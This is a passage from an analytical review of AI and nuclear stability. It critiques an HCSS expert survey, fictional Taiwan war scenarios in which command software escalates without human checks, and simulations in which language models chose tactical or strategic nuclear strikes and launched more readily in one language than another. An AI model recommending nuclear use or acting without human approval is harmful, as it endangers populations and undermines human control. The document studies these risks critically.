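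A person at the end of the process does not guarantee a real check either. Ellison and colleagues cite press reports that officers using Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting bombing targets, did not have to examine thoroughly why it had chosen a target. They fear that nuclear crews who trained with a dead hand could similarly get into the habit of not checking thoroughly. The Lavender reports also suggest that the legal and ethical objections behind the low score for use in 2022 restrain armed forces less than van Hooft and colleagues expected, at least outside nuclear forces.

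### What 25 experts thought

Ellison and colleagues did desk research and surveyed 25 specialists in strategic stability, deterrence and disarmament from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. The experts scored each technology's impact on stability in eight military tasks, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (greatest). For each task, the table shows the share of experts who gave AI a 4 or 5, beside the technology with the largest such share.

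| Task | AI | Leading technology |
|---|---|---|
| First strike on warning of an attack | 24% | Hypersonic missiles, 68% |
| "Bolt from the blue" (attack without notice) | 19% | Hypersonic missiles, 56% |
| Disrupting the enemy's targeting and analysis | 66% | Space systems, 81% |
| Deception | 52% | AI and cyber weapons, 52% each |
| Disrupting communications | 42% | Space systems, 85% |
| Delegating launch authority | 42% | AI, 42% |
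| Concealing forces | 28% | Space systems, 42% |
| Protecting forces | 19% | Space systems, 47% |

AI scores highest for interfering with an enemy's ability to find targets and analyse incoming attacks, and much lower for the two kinds of surprise or disarming attack. The experts therefore seem to have worried more about AI spoiling information than about AI finding submarines, although the submarine danger gets more space in the study's section on AI and first strikes.

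The survey's percentages are less precise than they look because so few people answered that one person moves a figure by four to five points. The percentages for hypersonic missiles match whole numbers of people out of 25, but those for the other technologies match whole numbers out of 21, allowing for some rounding down. AI's 66%, for example, is 14 of 21. Ellison and colleagues do not explain the difference.

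Even the lead of hypersonic missiles is uncertain. For a first strike, 17 of 25 people gave them a high score, and 13 of 21 gave one to space systems. If the four extra people who rated hypersonics all gave them a high score, the other 21 gave each technology 13 high scores. The two could also be tied for the "bolt from the blue", with 10 high scores each among those 21.

The experts must have scored each technology separately, although Ellison and colleagues write that they "ranked" them. In a true ranking, each person would give exactly one 4 and one 5, so the percentages for a task would add up to about 200. For disrupting communications, they add up to 270. A score of 42% for AI therefore does not mean that the experts placed it above or below anything else.

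The scale also measures the size of an effect but not its direction. An expert could give a 5 to a technology that hides submarines because it would make a first strike less attractive, so a high score does not necessarily indicate concern. The experts also had to rate technologies separately even when they work together. Satellites may need AI to identify objects in their images, so some of the concern about AI may appear under space systems, much as it appeared under remote sensing in 2022.

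The survey gives limited support to the claim that the dead hand is AI's most destabilising use. Fourteen experts gave AI a high score for disrupting targeting and analysis, compared with nine for delegating launch authority. Both judgements could be right if a dead hand is unlikely but catastrophic, since the experts gave only one score for impact and none for likelihood. Delegation also includes giving authority to junior officers, so the second figure doesn't cover the dead hand alone. The survey records what specialists believed by early 2025 and cannot measure the technologies' actual effect on stability.

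### Can Europe negotiate with China?

Ellison and colleagues use these findings to make five recommendations to European governments. Governments should build on shared concerns about attacks on satellites, which could blind warning systems and fill orbits with debris. They should consider limiting their own use of AI in military systems, especially in decisions to use force, as a signal to Beijing. They should also be open about the purpose of their hypersonic missiles, consult more closely with France and Britain on nuclear matters, and keep talking to China through officials and independent experts. Their summary on the HCSS website narrows the AI proposal to nuclear decisions. Armed forces would find this version easier to accept, but it would leave most military AI unrestricted.

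China has stayed outside most arms control agreements apart from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ellison and colleagues attribute this mainly to Chinese distrust of Washington, and add that stricter export rules could hurt China's arms industry. Beijing tends to see arms control on new technology as an American attempt to limit its military rise. It also declined to endorse the document on military AI that some 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. Europe also has its own tensions with China, whose aircraft harassed the Dutch frigate Tromp in the East China Sea that summer. A European government that negotiated separately with China could also face retaliation from Washington.

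The study's case for talks rests on the claim that Europe and China share a concern about these technologies. The survey included experts from East Asia, but Ellison and colleagues do not report these experts' answers separately or say whether any of them were Chinese. Their footnotes cite few Chinese authors. Even if China does share the concern, Europe has limited means of acting on it, because China mainly objects to American forces. European restraint on AI might earn some goodwill, but it would not make Chinese missiles safer from the United States.

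The best evidence of common ground is the pledge Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which followed a joint American, British and French position from 2022. In their introduction, Ellison and colleagues describe the pledge as a promise that AI would not replace human control over nuclear weapons, but in their conclusions they write that the two countries agreed to abstain from integrating AI into NC3, which would be a far larger commitment. The pledge allows software to analyse warnings and recommend a response as long as a person makes the decision, and that person could still act on corrupted data.

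Governments also have not settled what human control means. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds little clarity about national positions or terms such as "human-in-the-loop". SIPRI warns that this confusion could delay common standards. Two governments could both claim to honour the pledge while giving their officers very different amounts of time and information.

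Conditions for arms control have since worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Assessing Strategic Risks after the Expiration of New START*, argues that without its transparency rules the two sides will increasingly plan for the worst case. In September, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the United States, China and Russia were all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons. Ellison and colleagues had warned of such a spiral, but these accounts point to rivalry and perceived gaps in deterrence as its causes and do not show that AI started it.

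### Later work at HCSS

HCSS has continued to study the subject with a wider focus. In *De Oorlog van Morgen* (The War of Tomorrow), published in 2025, Sweijs and Martijn Kitzen argue, according to Willemsen's summary, that technologies such as AI-driven targeting, autonomous weapons and hypersonic missiles are eroding traditional models of deterrence and accelerating escalation. This is a firmer claim than the expert survey can support. In the same year, HCSS launched On Future War, a research programme that covers autonomous systems and drone swarms and uses scenarios and wargames.

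HCSS researchers have also begun to use AI to study adversaries. For a report on whether Russia could rebuild its army and threaten NATO, Stephan De Spiegeleire and Hryhorii Pavlenko used language models to process many Russian-language sources and help write up the results. They listed the models, including GPT-4o, as co-authors. The wider project has analysed more than 250,000 sources. The report is a proof of concept, and the approach could help Western analysts avoid misreading Russian strategy. But software that analyses published Russian sources would itself be an easy target for reflexive control.

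## Scenarios and simulated crises: how AI could speed up escalation

Researchers write scenarios or simulate crises to study how one event leads to the next, which the 25 experts' scores of AI's dangers do not describe. HCSS has helped publish such scenarios through the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM).

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission in 2023, at the first international summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague, and asked HCSS to be its secretariat. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commission's main report, lists a chair, Byung-se Yun, and 17 commissioners from fields such as computer science, law and strategy. Lindelauf was one of the expert advisers, Sweijs was the scientific adviser, and Sofia Romansky, an HCSS analyst, was the penholder. But only the chair and commissioners are responsible for the report's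 conclusions.

The advisers also wrote policy notes under their own names. The British foreign ministry paid for the series, the advisers chose their own topics, and the notes do not represent the commission's views. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), James Johnson, who directs strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, uses two fictional wars to explain how AI could turn a small clash into a nuclear crisis.

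### Two fictional wars over Taiwan

Johnson starts from the stability-instability paradox, an idea he credits to Glenn Snyder. Nuclear weapons discourage two states from fighting a major war, because both would lose too much. Each may therefore feel safe starting a smaller fight, expecting the other to keep it small. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

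This arrangement works only while governments can stop a small fight from growing. Johnson thinks AI makes that harder because it leaves less time to decide and its reasoning is difficult to inspect. Software may also fail to account for the political context of an ambiguous move, and operators may trust its output too much or misunderstand it.

In the "2030 Flash War" scenario, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel during a routine exercise. China's command software classifies the collision as a deliberate provocation. It recommends sending drones to watch Taiwan's navy and mobilising missile defences, and no officer checks whether the collision was an accident. Taiwan's software classifies the Chinese moves as hostile and deploys coastal missile batteries without waiting for human approval. Both systems then misclassify routine manoeuvres as preparations to attack.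 Recommendations arrive faster than the operators can assess them, and nobody makes effective use of the diplomatic channels that might have calmed the crisis. It ends in a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours.

In "Operation Island Freedom", China plans to invade Taiwan using semi-autonomous drones and AI-enabled logistics. The United States sends autonomous submarines and other AI-enabled forces. When a Chinese drone swarm flies a reconnaissance mission, software on an American ship misclassifies it as an imminent attack and strikes first, and nobody on board stops it. Chinese software classifies the strike as deliberate escalation and recommends retaliation, including a limited nuclear demonstration to deter the Americans. The demonstration goes ahead before the operators fully understand what has happened. Johnson does not say whether an officer approved it.

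### How far the stories can be trusted

Johnson argues that fiction can reveal routes to war that ordinary analysis misses. That is a reasonable use for it, but a story cannot show how likely its ending is. If a story has six steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a less than 2% chance of happening (0.5 to the power of 6). The total risk of war would be higher, because other sequences could also lead to war. Johnson gives no probability for any step.

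The ending of the first story does not follow from its beginning. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and the United States never appears, so it is unclear who exchanges nuclear fire with whom. Johnson does not explain how the two sides get from the last specific move, the deployment of coastal missiles, to nuclear weapons. Two days is also a long time compared with the minutes of the 2010 flash crash. Leaders could telephone each other many times in 48 hours, and the speed of the software does not explain why they don't.

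The second story is more complete, but it requires China to let a recommendation for nuclear use take effect without a considered human decision. That would break the pledge Xi made with Biden in 2024. The trigger is also weak, because a state that has just launched an invasion expects to lose some equipment.

Johnson's best support is in a footnote about a war game on Taiwan run by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Each side crossed red lines that the other did not know about, and the organisers concluded that China might stage a nuclear demonstration despite its no-first-use policy. But people played that game, so it suggests that a war over Taiwan could escalate this way without AI.

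In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, the kind of error Johnson fears. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the report and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, a check that is missing from Johnson's stories. Michael Horowitz, a member of the commission and co-author of the survey experiment on automatic launch, recalls the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) but notes that the system did not use machine learning. He thinks it is too early to judge empirically how AI affects strategic stability.

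Johnson recommends international safety standards for military AI, human authority over the use of force, and arms control agreements that restrict fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations. He also wants rivals to hold joint exercises, and governments to fund research and train officers in the limits of AI. Restricting autonomy in nuclear operations could prevent the ending of the second story. Human oversight alone would do little in the first story, where people are present but overwhelmed. Requiring several people to confirm any high-stakes action, as Johnson proposes, would help more because it would slow the crisis down. Armed forces may resist that delay because a slow response to a real attack could lose them a ship.

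Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. States would use it to share information about the systems they deploy. This proposal suits the collision in the first story better than most of Johnson's do.

In another footnote, Johnson cites a 2021 article by Andrew Futter and Benjamin Zala as a counterpoint to the common view that AI-enabled weapons necessarily cause instability and escalation, but he neither explains nor answers their argument. Horowitz gives fuller reasons to doubt that view. Leaders who know that AI is risky may be more careful about where they use it, and a state has little reason to risk relying on fast software if it is confident in its second-strike capability, but more reason if it fears for its forces. If so, even a false belief that AI can find submarines could push governments to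 automate their response.

Horowitz also expects the danger to change over time. Users tend to overrate a new technology and stop looking for its mistakes, but later they may distrust it even after it has become reliable. Johnson's stories fit the early period of too much trust.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers can't experiment on a real nuclear crisis, but they can simulate one with language models playing the leaders or advising them. None of the three studies here is HCSS work, but Kenneth Payne, who wrote *AI Arms and Influence*, has links to the institute. He is the King's College strategist whom Wilner and Babb cited on AI and offence, and is also a commissioner. *Anticipating Regret* (Payne, 2025), a guest paper that Sweijs edited for HCSS, examines why the West failed to deter Russia from invading Ukraine. It is a psychological study, separate from the simulations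 in *AI Arms and Influence*.

For those simulations, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, 329 turns in total. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

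Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents caused the other two. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is the closest the simulations come to testing Johnson's worry about time, though the deadline limited how many turns a losing side had left to recover, not how long the model had to think. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios.

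The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. It counts every move that scored 450 or more on the game's scale, but the moves at 850 and 950 only threaten a strategic attack, and no weapon explodes. Claude once chose the 850 move because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". An accident could also turn a threat into a strike the model hadn't chosen, and 86% of games had at least one accident.

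The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that made the more extreme move generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Two games ended with a winning nuclear strike on the last turn, when the loser had no chance to retaliate. In a real war, the loser would still have its submarines to retaliate with. In one scenario, the models were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate".

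A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In these 76, each model advised a real state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

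The models often answered the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

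These were single multiple-choice questions, so no opponent responded and no crisis could build up. The study also has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China war game by Max Lamparth and others, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models one move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and launching always won. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The game cannot test deterrence because retaliation is impossible, but it does show that the results of a safety test in one language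 may not hold in another. That would matter in a crisis between Washington and Beijing, although Touchent did not test Chinese.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Study | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Lead a state against a rival over many turns | 64% of games (moves scoring 450 or more) |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options as an adviser | Under 2% of answers |
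| Touchent | Make one move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The difference in units alone can't explain such a large gap. The rate of nuclear use depends heavily on the task, so none of these figures predicts what a model would recommend to a real military staff. The studies also leave out the kind of mistake that drives escalation in both of Johnson's stories, where software misclassifies an event at sea. The models in the studies received a written description of the situation and had to decide how to respond.

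### The commission's report and the response of states

In its report, the commission warns against the kind of argument Johnson makes. It says nobody should define the risks of AI by what systems could "potentially do", and that claims about speculative capabilities can obscure the real dangers. By that standard, the two wars illustrate Johnson's argument but are not evidence for it.

The commission treats command, control and communications, including nuclear systems, as a priority because AI is brittle and mistakes there would be grave. It adds that surveillance data passes through command systems, which compounds the risks of using AI for both surveillance and command. In Johnson's second story, which follows this pattern, a misread drone flight leads to a recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

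One of the report's five core recommendations is that states agree, "at a legally binding level", to keep the decision to authorise nuclear use under human control. GC REAIM then says states could do this through national policy declarations or an international agreement. But a later government can usually withdraw a policy declaration, so this easier route may not achieve the stated aim.

The recommendation also covers only the authorisation itself. Like the pledge by Biden and Xi, it would still let software classify events and suggest responses, the steps where the errors in Johnson's stories begin. *Responsible by Design*, the UN disarmament office's account of an event about the report, describes a broader red line against integrating AI into nuclear decision-making.

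States have so far accepted general principles more readily than binding rules. The 2023 summit in The Hague produced a Call to Action that 58 states endorsed. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 63 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, but China did not. The blueprint's text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, lists an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. SIPRI (2025) counts the summit's action plan among the few state-led initiatives that directly address AI in nuclear weapons and related systems.

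In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI and international security, and GC REAIM contributed its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* to the Secretary-General's report on the subject. In 2025 the commission also planned an event for diplomats at the assembly's disarmament committee, according to HCSS. Jensen and colleagues report that by August 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had said in some form that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
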